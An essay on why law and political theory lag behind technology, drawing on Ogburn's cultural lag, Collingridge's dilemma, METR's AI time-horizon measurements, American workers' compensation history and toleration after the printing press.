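# Why political theory and governance lag behind technology, and what this means for advanced AI

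## What it means to say that governance lags behind technology

Governance lag is the delay between when a technology creates a need for a new rule or institution and when one takes effect. Governance here includes legislation, agencies, treaties, technical standards and the rules that companies set for themselves. The idea that governance trails technology dates back at least to 1922, when the American sociologist William Ogburn named it "cultural lag". Lawyers have since applied it to railways, computers, fertility treatment and the internet. People now make the claim most urgently about artificial intelligence.

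Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) give a typical account of the lag in the second *International AI Safety Report*, written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations. They write that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while a major law usually takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. A rule that suited the systems available when it was first drafted may therefore not suit those on sale when it takes effect. Even a description of the technology is hard to keep up to date. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) conceded that one edition a year could not capture the pace, and issued an update between editions.

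Their subject is the general-purpose AI model, which can do many different tasks and which firms can build into many products. A frontier model is one of the most capable of these at a given time. A capability is something a technology can do, whether or not anyone uses it for that yet. Deployment means putting the technology to use, which may happen much later. The two differ in AI because the leading companies run internal systems that are more capable than anything they offer to the public, as Bengio and colleagues point out.

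### The dates inside a lag

The claim that "the law is years behind" leaves out when the lag starts and ends. At least seven dates could mark the start or the end. A hypothetical example shows how much the length of the lag depends on which dates are chosen.

| Date | Event | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| January 2020 | A laboratory builds a program that can copy any voice from a ten-second recording | Capability |
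| January 2021 | A company puts the program on sale | Deployment |
| July 2021 | A thief uses a copied voice to empty a pensioner's bank account | Harm |
| July 2023 | Police notice that hundreds of thefts share this method | Recognition |
| January 2025 | Parliament passes a law that obliges sellers to mark copied voices | Decision |
| January 2026 | The law takes effect | Entry into force |
| January 2028 | A regulator fines a seller for the first time | Enforcement |

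The length of the lag depends on which events it is measured between, so three different figures can all be correct. A critic of the government can say that the state took eight years, counting from when the capability first existed to when the law was enforced. The responsible minister can answer that parliament acted within eighteen months of learning about the problem. The pensioner counts four and a half years, from the theft to the day the law took effect.

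The proper start date for measuring lag depends on when a technology "calls for" a rule, which is a judgment about how bad the first harm would be. If the first harm is a sum of money that a court can order someone to repay, it seems fair to start the clock when the harm occurs, or even when it is recognized, because a rule in 2020 would have rested on guesswork. If the first harm could kill thousands of people or be impossible to undo, the rule is needed as soon as the capability exists, and a legislature that reacts within a week of the disaster is still late. Much of the disagreement over whether AI law is behind is about this judgment, and counting the months of delay can't resolve it.

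The stages can also come in a different order. People can recognise a danger before the capability exists, and a rule can be in force before anyone deploys the technology, in which case the lag is zero or negative. Not every interval is a failure. Legislatures often leave time between decision and entry into force so that firms can prepare. A long wait between entry into force and the first penalty is more ambiguous, because it may mean that everyone complies or that the regulator has no staff.

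### Too early to know, too late to change

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma that makes governance hard to time well. The information problem is that nobody can easily predict a technology's effects on society until people have developed it extensively and use it widely. The power problem is that by then the technology is entrenched, and changing it is slow and expensive.

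In the invented example, a rule in 2020 would have burdened almost no one, because the voice program had no customers. But no one could have known whether its main users would be thieves, film studios or patients who had lost their speech. By 2025 parliament knows who the main users are, but businesses depend on the program and will fight the law.

Collingridge wanted society to keep technologies easy to change, rather than forbid every new one until its makers prove it safe. He favored small steps, flexible designs, decisions shared among many people, and learning quickly from mistakes while they are still easy to fix. This advice is sensible when mistakes do little harm, but it offers much less when a single mistake could be very large.

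Bengio and colleagues restate this dilemma for AI as the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, and one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. Karnofsky (2025), in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years*, argues that the information problem is worse for AI than usual. Until roughly a decade ago, anyone could list simple things that computers could not do, such as recognising an object in a photograph, and policy could rely on the list. AI no longer has stable limits of that kind. For almost anything a person can do, there is a real chance that an AI system will soon do it, so there are many possible risks, most of which cannot yet be observed. If governments wait until researchers understand a risk rigorously, it may already be too high.

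AI also changes the power problem. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can download and run it, and nobody can recall the model afterwards. Entrenchment in Collingridge's sense normally builds up over years as people come to depend on a product, but when a model's weights are published, part of it happens on the day of release.

Collingridge's short formula leaves out cases where someone already has the information but the public cannot check it. In autumn 2026 METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic then used its right to censor non-public information to remove most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for its conclusions. Anthropic's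 stated reason was that the details might speed up other AI developers. That may well be true, but the removal leaves legislators relying on METR's judgment rather than on the data.

The Collingridge dilemma would exist even if technology moved slowly. The "pacing problem", the subject of a 2011 book edited by Gary Marchant, Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert, is about speed. The problem is that lawmakers write rules for a world they treat as static, and the institutions that could revise those rules are getting slower because legislatures deadlock and agencies have to produce ever more analysis before they can regulate.

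A US food law shows how rules can stay fixed while knowledge changes. In 1958, when carcinogens seemed rare, Congress banned any food additive that caused cancer in people or animals. Evidence soon suggested that at least half of all chemicals could cause some cancer in animals at very high doses. Agencies tried to exempt trivial risks, but courts refused to let them, and Congress did not change the text until 1996. The antitrust case against Microsoft shows how slowly legal institutions can act. In 2001, a US appeals court complained that it had to judge conduct from six years earlier, a very long time in the computer industry.

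On this account, the lag can be reduced by slowing the technology down or by making the legal system adapt faster. The 2011 discussion all but dismissed slowing down as contrary to historical experience, especially for technologies with economic or military value, and focused on speeding up the law. Slowing down has since gained unexpected advocates, including Anthropic's chief executive, who had asked for a slower pace by November 2026, according to Infobae.

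The pacing problem is well supported on the speed of technology, with counts of transistors, patents and gene sequences, but the evidence that law is slow is mainly anecdotes and a long series of experts who feel that regulation is behind. The food case is not even clearly about technology, since it was better knowledge of cancer that overtook the 1958 rule. And a rising number of patents does not by itself show that any law needs to change.

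### Four problems under one phrase

The Australian legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses (2003) starts from that last gap in *Adapting the Law to Technological Change*. She argues that most new technology creates no need for the law to catch up. Killing someone with a newly designed device is murder, just as it is with bare hands, and the ordinary rules of the road apply to the latest model of car. Problems arise only when a technology makes new forms of conduct possible and existing rules fit that conduct badly.

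The picture of a race between law and technology also assumes that each is a single thing whose position on a shared track can be measured. Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, finds that nobody defends this assumption. The picture leaves out the fact that law helps shape a technology from the start. Bennett Moses replaces the race with four distinct problems.

Sometimes a new activity needs special rules. In the 1920s, American radio stations interfered with one another so badly that people feared listeners would soon hear nothing but noise. No existing rule about property or nuisance would have allocated frequencies, and Congress passed the Radio Act of 1927 to impose order.

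Sometimes rules exist, but it is unclear how they apply to a new technology. In vitro fertilisation made it possible for divorcing couples to fight over frozen embryos, as a Tennessee couple did in *Davis v. Davis*. The trial judge treated the embryos as children and awarded custody to the wife. The appeals court gave the couple joint control. The state's supreme court then held that embryos were neither persons nor property, and weighed the interests of the two parties.

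A rule may also cover too little or too much. American courts admitted business records as evidence without testimony from their author only if, among other conditions, the entry was the original or the first permanent copy. Computers constantly update records and discard the original, so the rule excluded computer print-outs even though they served the same purpose as a ledger. An old doctrine of land ownership covered too much, because it gave an owner everything above the soil up to the heavens. An English court noted in 1815 that, under this doctrine, a balloonist would trespass against the occupier of every field he crossed.

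Finally, a rule can become obsolete because the reason for it has gone. A California statute of 1872 conclusively presumed that a husband who lived with his wife and was not impotent was the father of her child, probably to avoid speculation about paternity when no one could prove it. Courts began to use blood tests in paternity suits in the 1930s, but the legislature did not change the rule to allow for them until 1980. The reason for the radio rules has also partly gone, because engineers have found ways for several transmitters to share a frequency.

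Several of these repairs came from courts rather than legislatures. Since judges cannot refuse a case just because the technology is new, Bennett Moses calls courts a default forum. In 1955, for example, an English court had to decide when a contract accepted by telex was formed, and it chose the rule for telephone calls over the rule for letters. Measuring lag by statutes alone therefore overstates how long the law goes without a rule. But a court acts only once there is a dispute, normally after someone has suffered a loss, which is too late for a harm that must not happen even once.

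Sorting claims about AI into these four groups makes them easier to assess. A swindler who uses a language model commits fraud under existing law. Whether the model's developer is also liable is uncertain. Bengio and colleagues observe that responsibility is spread over developers, application builders, deployers and users, and that harm is hard to trace to a particular design choice. They also describe a rule that may cover too little. Some governments impose duties based on how much computation was used to train a model, but developers can now improve performance by using more computation each time the model answers. A duty to test a model for dangerous capabilities before release would be a special rule, because general law on fraud or negligence includes no such duty. People who say that AI has outrun the law mostly have this last group in mind.

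### Measuring the lag in capability

How much a two-year lag matters depends on how far the technology moved in those two years. For AI, the best-known measure of this progress is the 50% time horizon, which Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues at METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It rates the difficulty of the tasks a model can do by how long those tasks take people.

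The method, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets it out, starts with people. METR pays skilled professionals to carry out tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. The AI model then attempts each task six times, with software tools at its disposal. METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task. In simplified form:

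P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, b sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the horizon. When t equals h, t/h is 1 and the chance of success is one half. That one half is an average over tasks with very uneven results. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on around a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

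METR's January 2026 table gave a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. In March 2026, METR evaluated an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and found a time horizon of at least 16 hours. At 16 hours, the increase is about 270-fold, or eight doublings in 36 months, which is one every four and a half months.

If the horizon doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(L/d) during a lag of L months. If d is four and a half and a law takes two years from proposal to entry into force, the horizon will be about 40 times as long by the time the law takes effect. Kwa and colleagues originally estimated a doubling time of about seven months for the period since 2019, and at that slower rate the horizon still grows by a factor of about 11 in two years. Capability therefore changes much more during the same delay than it would for a technology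 that changes little from year to year.

The figure of 270 is uncertain, however. Its two ends come from different versions of the estimate, because METR published the value for GPT-4, corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026, and then added Claude Mythos Preview. The upper end is also near the limit of what the tests can measure. METR needs tasks that a model fails in order to pin down its horizon, and it was running out of them. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that the estimate of 12 hours for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks.

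Reanalyses suggest that the trend is more reliable than any single point on it. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in estimates of how long tasks take humans through the calculation. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

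A subtler difficulty is that equal multiples of task length do not represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking humans between about 2 and 30 minutes hardly get harder for AI as they get longer. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Of the eight doublings described above, about three, those from 3.5 minutes to half an hour, were easy. The remaining five, a 32-fold increase, are more impressive.

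The 16-hour result comes from METR's older tasks. In November 2026, METR published new, harder evaluations of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). They include much longer and more open-ended work, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities kept growing exponentially, but models were weaker at work that required judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

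Results from ordinary work support the same conclusion. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents' success rate on the company's own research tasks in October 2026 was 46% for tasks of two to four hours and 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. If real work resembled METR's tests, a model with a 16-hour horizon should complete well over half of both. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes from such data that the charts are badly misleading about both the present level and the rate of growth. He seems to be right about the level, at least for this kind of work. His case on growth is less complete, because OpenAI's figures in March were 23% and 13%. Success on the longer tasks therefore nearly tripled in seven months, which is still fast compared with a legislative process that takes years. According to Infobae's summary, METR's study of Anthropic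 also found that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

A 270-fold increase in a model's horizon does not mean a 270-fold increase in danger. METR measures horizons on software tasks and expects those in other fields to differ by several orders of magnitude. The harm a model can do also depends on who has access to it, what safeguards surround it and what its users want, and the horizon measures none of these. Models may also give dangerous help on short tasks. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The longest horizons that year were still a matter of hours. To know when a rule on such weapons is due, a government would need tests of that particular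 capability before a model's release.

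## Injured factory workers in the United States, 1850 to 1915

In *Social Change*, Ogburn (1922) argued that laws trail technology and tried to measure one such lag. He estimated that American industry began to need a new law on injured workers about half a century before that law arrived.

Ogburn's hypothesis distinguishes two parts of a society's culture. Material culture consists of physical things such as houses, factories, machines and raw materials. Adaptive culture is the set of customs, beliefs, laws and institutions through which people adjust to those things. The two depend on each other but change at different speeds. When new machines alter the material conditions, the old adaptive culture persists for a while, even though it fits the new conditions less well than it fitted the old. Ogburn drew the two as lines, with the material conditions changing at point a and the adaptive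 culture at a later point b, and he called the time between a and b a period of maladjustment.

He introduced the idea with American forests, which were once so plentiful that settlers could cut them down freely with little harm. He thought a growing industrial population needed conservation by about 1875, but no extensive conservation movement began until about 1904.

To prove a lag, Ogburn thought he had to show that the old law had suited the old conditions, that it suited the new ones worse, and that some other law would suit them better, because a law's age alone does not prove a lag. He chose industrial accidents because there was enough data to attempt this proof.

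### Negligence and its three defences

Before machine industry, most Americans farmed, and people made goods by hand with simple tools. Accidents at work were few. Under the common law, which judges build up through their decisions, an injured worker, like anyone else who was hurt, had to show that somebody's negligence had caused the injury, and that person then paid damages. For example, a man gored by a vicious bull that had got loose might recover damages from whoever had failed to secure it. Ogburn considered this reasonable for a world of farms and workshops.

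As industry grew, employers developed three defences against injured workers' claims, beginning with an English case in 1837 and a South Carolina railway case in 1841.

Under "assumption of risk", a worker who took a job accepted its ordinary dangers. In Washington State, according to *The Timing of Workers' Compensation's Enactment in the United States* (Fishback and Kantor, 2000), an employer could send a worker back to a machine after he had reported that it had no safety guard. If the machine then injured him, the employer could escape liability because the worker had known of the danger. The state's supreme court ended this in 1902.

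An employer owed nothing if the worker's own carelessness had contributed to the accident ("contributory negligence") or if another employee had caused it (the "fellow-servant rule"). The fellow-servant rule covered many accidents in large factories, where each worker's safety depended on what many others did.

Many victims therefore got little or nothing. According to the economic historian Price Fishback, about half of the families of workers killed on the job received some payment, and the average payment was about one year's income. Ogburn cites a New York study of 902 temporary injuries in which 397 workers received nothing and another 304 recovered less than half of their lost wages and expenses. An Ohio commission found that workers who won waited more than a year on average, and legal expenses took between 10% and 50% of court awards.

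Workmen's compensation covered workplace injuries regardless of who was at fault. A worker hurt on the job received medical treatment and, if the injury lasted more than several days, weekly payments of up to roughly two-thirds of his wage. The families of workers who died received burial expenses and a weekly payment. In return, workers gave up the right to sue for negligence. Employers now paid for accidents that were nobody's fault, but they no longer risked a large jury award.

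### How Ogburn dated the lag

The end of the lag was fairly easy to date. No state had a compensation law in force before 1910. Five did at the start of 1912, 22 by 1915 and 42 by 1921. Ogburn chose about 1915 because by the end of that year every highly industrialised state except Pennsylvania and Delaware had a law. He counted laws only once they were in force, so his total for the start of 1912 is smaller than the number passed by then. Fishback lists nine states that passed one in 1911 alone.

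The start was much harder to date. Nobody had kept national statistics of early industrial accidents, so Ogburn used the growth of industry instead. In 1840 the United States had fewer than 3,000 miles of railway and produced less than 2 million tons of coal. By 1870 it produced about 30 million tons, and a fifth of the population lived in towns of more than 8,000 people. The 1870 census was also the first with occupational figures he could compare with later ones. It recorded 3.5 million men working in manufacturing, mining, transport and trade.

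To turn workers into deaths he needed an accident rate, and the one he had was for 1913. It put deaths at 0.73 per 1,000 employed men across all occupations. After taking out farm workers, soldiers and some others, Ogburn arrived at about 1 per 1,000. For 1870 this gives

3,500,000 × 1/1,000 = 3,500 deaths.

For every worker killed in 1917, an estimated 30 injuries disabled a worker for at least four weeks and 100 disabled a worker for less time. Ogburn applied the same ratios to the years from 1870 to 1910.

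| Period | Deaths | Disabled for four weeks or more | Disabled for less than four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1870 | 3,500 | about 100,000 | 350,000 |
| 1870 to 1910 | 300,000 | 9 million | 30 million |

The figure of 300,000 deaths assumes an average of 7.5 million men working for forty years, which is plausible because their number grew from 3.5 million in 1870 to 10 million in 1900. The death rate is less reliable, because Ogburn took it from 1913 and applied it to men who had worked with different machines 43 years earlier. He acknowledged this but argued that even half the rate would mean a fairly large number of accidents in 1870, and that the early rates may have been higher. Later evidence doesn't settle whether his rate was too high or too low. Fishback and Kantor report that the death rate in coal mines rose by roughly 20% between the 1890s and the 1900s, while the rates on railways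 and in metal mines appear to have fallen.

The 300,000 figure is also not the number of lives that an earlier law would have saved, because compensation mostly helps people after they are hurt. Ogburn still expected it to prevent some accidents, since employers would have to pay for each one, and he pointed to a group of iron and steel plants where the accident rate fell by about half between 1912 and 1917. But a national safety campaign began at almost the same time as the compensation laws, and he accepted that the laws were not the only cause of the decline.

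Ogburn concluded that the United States had needed workers' compensation laws since some time between 1850 and 1870. A rough calculation supports the later date, but the earlier one rests on little more than his view that industry could have borne the cost from the beginning. Taken literally, his dates give a lag of 45 to 65 years.

### Why the laws came when they did

Other countries with similar machines acted much sooner. Germany and Austria passed compensation laws in the 1880s, and Britain, France, Italy and several others followed in the 1890s. Ogburn ruled out ignorance as the reason for the American delay because anyone could have copied Germany's 1884 plan. American states had no such model in the first part of his half-century, but from the 1880s they had one and did not adopt it for thirty years.

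Ogburn blamed the second part on class differences. Workers suffered the injuries, but legislatures also represented people who did not, including those who would have to pay. He thought the delay would probably have been shorter if everyone had been a worker at risk of injury. Another obstacle he mentioned was that most state legislatures met only once every two years.

Fishback and Kantor compared the states that adopted compensation early with those that adopted it late. In their account, unions did not want compensation around 1900 because they expected to win more by stripping employers of the three defences. The American Federation of Labor, the main union federation, did not support compensation until 1909. Some employers wanted to offer workers fixed benefits in return for a promise not to sue, but courts refused to enforce such a promise if it was made before an accident.

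The unions' campaign against the defences then changed what employers wanted. The number of states with laws limiting the defences rose from 7 in 1900 to 23 in 1911, and some courts also turned against employers, so nobody could be sure any longer who would win a case. Over the same years, the number of non-railway workplace accident cases that reached state supreme courts rose from 154 to 490. In Washington State, liability insurance for a new factory with every safety device rose from 45 cents to $1.50 per $100 of wages. Employers now found a fixed schedule of payments attractive, especially because they could recover part of the cost by paying non-union workers less. The National Association of Manufacturers endorsed compensation in 1911. By then employers, unions and insurers all expected to gain from it, and compensation laws spread very quickly.

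Fishback and Kantor expected states with more dangerous industries to adopt workers' compensation laws sooner, but found that the danger of a state's manufacturing had little effect on the timing. This counts against Ogburn's hypothesis, since accidents were the condition the laws were meant to adapt to. It doesn't refute the hypothesis, because states with more manufacturing did tend to act first. Manufacturing employed about 36% of workers in states that acted before 1913 and 16% in those that acted after 1916. Industry seems to have created both the problem and the organisations that pressed for a solution. But the cost and uncertainty of lawsuits affected the timing more than the number of men getting hurt did.

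Passing a law did not always end the lag, because courts or voters could block it. Maryland passed a limited compensation law for miners in 1902 and Montana passed one in 1909, but courts declared both unconstitutional. New York made compensation compulsory for especially dangerous work in 1910. The next year, in *Ives v. South Buffalo Railway*, a court struck down that law on the ground that it took employers' property without due process. New York had to amend its constitution before it could pass another compulsory law in 1913. Most other states avoided the constitutional problem by making compensation optional, while taking the three defences away from any employer who opted out. Missouri voters rejected compensation in 1920, 1922 and 1924 before approving it in 1926. Mississippi did not adopt it until 1948.

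None of these delays came from the speed of invention. Critics have often accused Ogburn of technological determinism, the belief that technology dictates how society develops, and Godin (2010), in *Innovation Without the Word*, finds many sentences in his work that can be read that way. Godin defends him, arguing that he set out to trace the effects of one important factor and did not deny the others. From the mid-1940s, Ogburn stressed that people have some freedom to choose what they do with a technology. The history of workers' compensation supports this later view better than his more sweeping statements.

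### Is "maladjustment" a fact or an opinion?

Calling a law maladjusted implies that a better one should have replaced it, which is a value judgement. In the 1930s, other sociologists were already questioning whether cultural lag was a neutral concept, according to *Sociology and Scientism*. *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, a thesis on the concept's reception, argues that it stayed popular into the 1950s partly because it let social scientists take sides while looking impartial. In *Cultural Lag Does Not Exist*, Osborne rejects the hypothesis as unsound, partly because it presumes that change is progress and relies on a biased selection of cases.

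The objection is strong here. A factory owner in 1880 might have believed that nobody should pay for an accident he did not cause. He could have accepted every number in Ogburn's tables and still denied that the law was late, because he would have thought negligence law was working as it should.

The same objection applies to the start date. If the lag ended in 1915, it lasted 65 years counting from 1850, when Ogburn thought industry could already afford to pay. It lasted 31 years counting from 1884, when Germany had its plan, and six counting from 1909, when the main American union federation asked for compensation.

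Ogburn conceded much of this himself. He wrote that whether a law fits its conditions is often a matter of opinion, that a proposed reform does not prove a lag, and that any new idea for a better law will make the existing one look late. In the compensation case, though, he had more than his own preferences to go on. He could compare how many victims each system paid, how long they waited and how much went to lawyers, and compensation did better on all three. Employers' associations and unions, which agreed on little else, had also both come to prefer it by 1911. This is good evidence that the old law was failing by then, but much weaker evidence about 1850, so the existence of the lag is more certain than its length.

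Ogburn's wider theory of cultural lag is harder to defend. Brinkman and Brinkman, who think it is useful for analysing social problems, quote the complaint that such a concept is vague enough to fit almost anything. Ogburn's other examples are open to that complaint. He listed six more possible lags, including American property taxes and the Hopi villages that stayed on steep mesas after the danger of attack had passed, but did not try to prove any of them.

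Ogburn analyzed only cases in which the law did not change before the material conditions, so his evidence cannot show how often rules come first. He accepted that they could, but wrote that this would take "a very high degree of planning, prediction and control". For factory accidents, legislators in 1840 would have had to foresee injuries from machines that hardly anyone yet worked with, invent a form of insurance that no country had tried, and make employers pay for it before most of the accidents had happened.

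## Political theory after the printing press, the factory and the computer

American laws on injured workers came decades after the machines that hurt them. Some writers argue more broadly that political thought also lags behind technology, with philosophers working out what a technology means for freedom, authority or justice only after it has disrupted all three.

Political thought can lag in three ways. Nobody may have thought of the principle a society needs, someone may have published it without anyone in power taking notice, or rulers may know it well and still not put it into law. More philosophy helps only in the first case. American states in 1890, for example, did not need a theorist to invent workmen's compensation, because Germany already had it.

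### Printing and religious toleration

The printing press is the usual example of political thought lagging behind technology. Samuel Hammond makes the argument in the Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023). Cheap print spread religious and political dissent and made people more aware of neighbours who thought differently. When controls on the English press collapsed in the 1640s, radical Protestants could find one another and organise against the established church, while Parliament was contesting the king's authority. The conflict ended in civil war and the king's execution.

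Rulers on the Continent also fought for decades before the Peace of Westphalia in 1648. In Hammond's account, liberty had until then mostly meant a lord's freedom to govern his own estate. The modern idea of individual liberty under impersonal law emerged with the nation-states that these wars helped create.

Hall (2026), in *Building Political Superintelligence*, draws a more hopeful lesson from the same history. He relies on Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician who traced the Enlightenment and modern democracy to printed books but also thought the age of printing exceptionally cruel. Hall estimates that Europe took about two centuries to work through the upheaval, and he doubts that we can take as long with AI. He also expects AI to be more centralised than printing was. Many towns had presses whose owners could print what they liked, whereas a few companies run the leading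 AI models and can alter them remotely at any time.

| Date | Event | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| About 1450 | Johannes Gutenberg prints with movable type in Mainz | Technology |
| 1517 | Martin Luther attacks the sale of indulgences, and printers spread his text | Conflict |
| 1554 | Sebastian Castellio publishes a case against executing heretics | Idea |
| 1555 | The Peace of Augsburg lets German princes choose Catholicism or Lutheranism for their lands | Law |
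| 1573 | Polish nobles pledge in the Warsaw Confederation not to fight one another over religion | Law |
| 1618 to 1648 | Thirty Years' War | Conflict |
| 1642 to 1651 | English civil wars | Conflict |
| 1651 | Thomas Hobbes publishes *Leviathan* | Idea |
| 1689 | Parliament passes the Toleration Act, and John Locke's *Letter Concerning Toleration* appears | Law and idea |

The Toleration Act came about 240 years after Gutenberg's press and 172 years after Luther's theses, but the idea of toleration appeared earlier. Castellio, a Protestant scholar in Basel, published a book on it a few months after Geneva burned the theologian Michael Servetus for heresy. He argued that Christians disagreed about too much for any of them to be sure who the heretics were. In a second book, he wrote that killing a man does not defend a doctrine but only kills a man. That book did not appear in print until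 1612, long after his death.

So the argument for toleration was available 37 years after Luther's protest and 135 years before Parliament acted. By 1573, Poland also provided a working example. England had both the idea and a model to follow, but was slow to adopt them.

Locke's *Letter*, written in exile in 1685, does not change this, because the English translation came out some months after Parliament had passed the Toleration Act, and the act was narrower than his argument. It freed most Protestant dissenters from penalties for worshipping outside the Church of England, but left them barred from public office and did nothing for Catholics.

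Hobbes is better evidence that theory came late. He based the state's authority on people's need for protection from one another, rather than on God or custom, and he published *Leviathan* after nine years of civil war. An earlier *Leviathan* might have made England more orderly, but probably not more tolerant, because Hobbes wanted the sovereign to control which doctrines people could teach in public, which was close to the opposite of what Castellio and Locke wanted.

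Institutions were not always slow. Hammond dates the collapse of press controls to 1643, but in 1641 Parliament had already abolished the court that enforced them. It responded to the free press within two years by bringing back licensing in 1643.

Jared Rubin (2014) estimated in *Printing and Protestants* that cities with a press by 1500 were at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1600. Rich or literate cities might have attracted both printers and reformers, so he used each city's distance from Mainz to isolate the effect of the press. This is good evidence that print helped the Reformation spread, but much weaker evidence that it caused the religious wars, since Bohemia had already fought a long religious war in the 1420s, before Gutenberg printed anything.

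### Factories and Dewey's scattered public

Critics of the factory were early too. Robert Owen, who ran cotton mills at New Lanark in Scotland, began campaigning in 1815 for a law to limit children's working hours, with paid inspectors to enforce it. In 1819 Parliament passed a weaker law that covered only cotton mills and had no inspectors. It did not create a factory inspectorate until 1833. Friedrich Engels's *The Condition of the Working Class in England*, published in 1845, drew heavily on official British reports, so Parliament already had many of his facts. In 1847 Parliament limited women and young people in textile mills to ten hours of work a day.

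The American philosopher John Dewey offered an explanation for such delays in *The Public and Its Problems* (1927). A deal between two people is private as long as its effects stop with them. If it has serious and lasting effects on others, they share an interest in controlling it, and Dewey called them a public. A public can act once it has officials to look after that interest, and Dewey understood the state as a public organized in this way. But steam, railways and the telegraph spread the effects of private decisions so widely that the people affected could no longer recognize themselves as a public. They had also inherited political institutions suited to small communities, which did not match the new publics.

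*AI as Social Technology* (2026), an essay by Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi for the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives the example of nineteenth-century grain farmers in the American Midwest. A national grain market needed standard grades so that a buyer in another city could trust a shipment without inspecting it. Chicago's grain elevator owners bought from farmers by grade, then mixed poorer grain with just enough good grain to qualify for a higher price. Farmers felt cheated, but they struggled to organise against a system that looked technical and was hard to explain.

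Dewey's account helps explain why ideas are ignored. People who do not know that they share a problem cannot press anyone to adopt its solution. In the invented case of the voice-copying program, the pensioners became a public in Dewey's sense as soon as the thefts multiplied, but they could not have campaigned together until police connected the thefts in 2023.

His remedy was to study social consequences better and communicate the results better. Experts could help, but he did not want them to rule, because the person who wears a shoe knows best where it pinches. But when a capability has not yet hurt anyone, its public consists of people who might be affected, and they have no experience of it to compare.

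One possible substitute is a mini-public, a small group of citizens who deliberate on behalf of the whole population. Farrell and Han (2025), in *AI and Democratic Publics*, compare it to a photograph that keeps the main features but blurs some details. They accept that AI might make the picture more accurate, but they think it implausible that such bodies could remove power relations from democracy. Workmen's compensation became law once unions and employers both wanted it, but a panel of well-informed citizens has no comparable way to press a legislature to act.

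### Jonas and the short reach of older ethics

The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas made a bolder claim than Hammond or Dewey, that the necessary ideas did not exist. In *Technology and Responsibility* (1973), he argued that all earlier ethics had assumed that the human condition was fixed, that people could easily work out what was good for human beings, and that human action did not reach very far.

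He illustrated this with a chorus from Sophocles' *Antigone* that praises human cleverness. In it, people plough the earth every year without wearing it out and fish the sea without emptying it. Nature needed no protection from people who could not seriously harm it, so ethics dealt with how people treated one another. It dealt only with people who were alive at the same time, as in the command to love one's neighbour.

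Acting well therefore required little technical knowledge. Kant thought that ordinary people could work out their duty without science or philosophy. Nobody blamed a person for the remote and unintended effects of a careful, well-meant act.

Modern technology, Jonas argued, undermines this arrangement. Its effects reach distant places and future generations, and many cannot be reversed. They also accumulate, so each decision is made in conditions that earlier ones have changed, and experience becomes a poor guide. Knowing the consequences of our actions therefore becomes a moral duty. But our ability to predict falls behind our ability to act, so we cannot fully carry out this duty, and an adequate ethics must acknowledge our ignorance.

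Jonas developed the argument in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, which he published in German in 1979 with nuclear war, ecological damage and genetic engineering in mind. Theis explains in *Hans Jonas' Ethik der Verantwortung* that Jonas's new principle was to act so that the effects are compatible with the permanence of true human life on earth. Jonas also advised giving more weight to bad forecasts than to good ones when so much is at stake.

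Jonas's history of ethics is too sweeping. The English philosopher Henry Sidgwick set out a long-range ethics in 1874, a century before Jonas. He wrote that the value of a person's happiness does not depend on when that person lives, so a utilitarian should care about posterity as much as about contemporaries. Jonas's complaint holds up better on how to act when nobody can foresee the effects, which Sidgwick did not explain. This problem is the information half of Collingridge's dilemma, restated as a moral problem. Jonas's advice about forecasts does not fully solve it, because the worst case of giving up a technology can also be terrible.

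### Winner and the politics of design

In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), the American political theorist Langdon Winner rejected the belief that technology is neutral and that its effects depend only on how people use it. Risse, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Past, Present, and Future of Democracy*, explains that Winner distinguished two ways in which a technology can be political. Some technologies can be designed in different ways, and the choice of design gives some people power over others. A road network, for example, can connect poor districts to jobs or cut them off. Other technologies strongly favour one arrangement of power however people design them. Atomic energy, for example, needs industrial, scientific and military elites to supply and guard it. Risse places AI in the first group. He thinks it could greatly strengthen democracy, but only if people make the effort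 to design it that way.

Winner's best-known example was a set of low bridges on Long Island, New York, which he said kept out buses and the poorer, often Black, passengers who depended on them. Later scholars have disputed that the planner, Robert Moses, chose their height to keep these passengers out.

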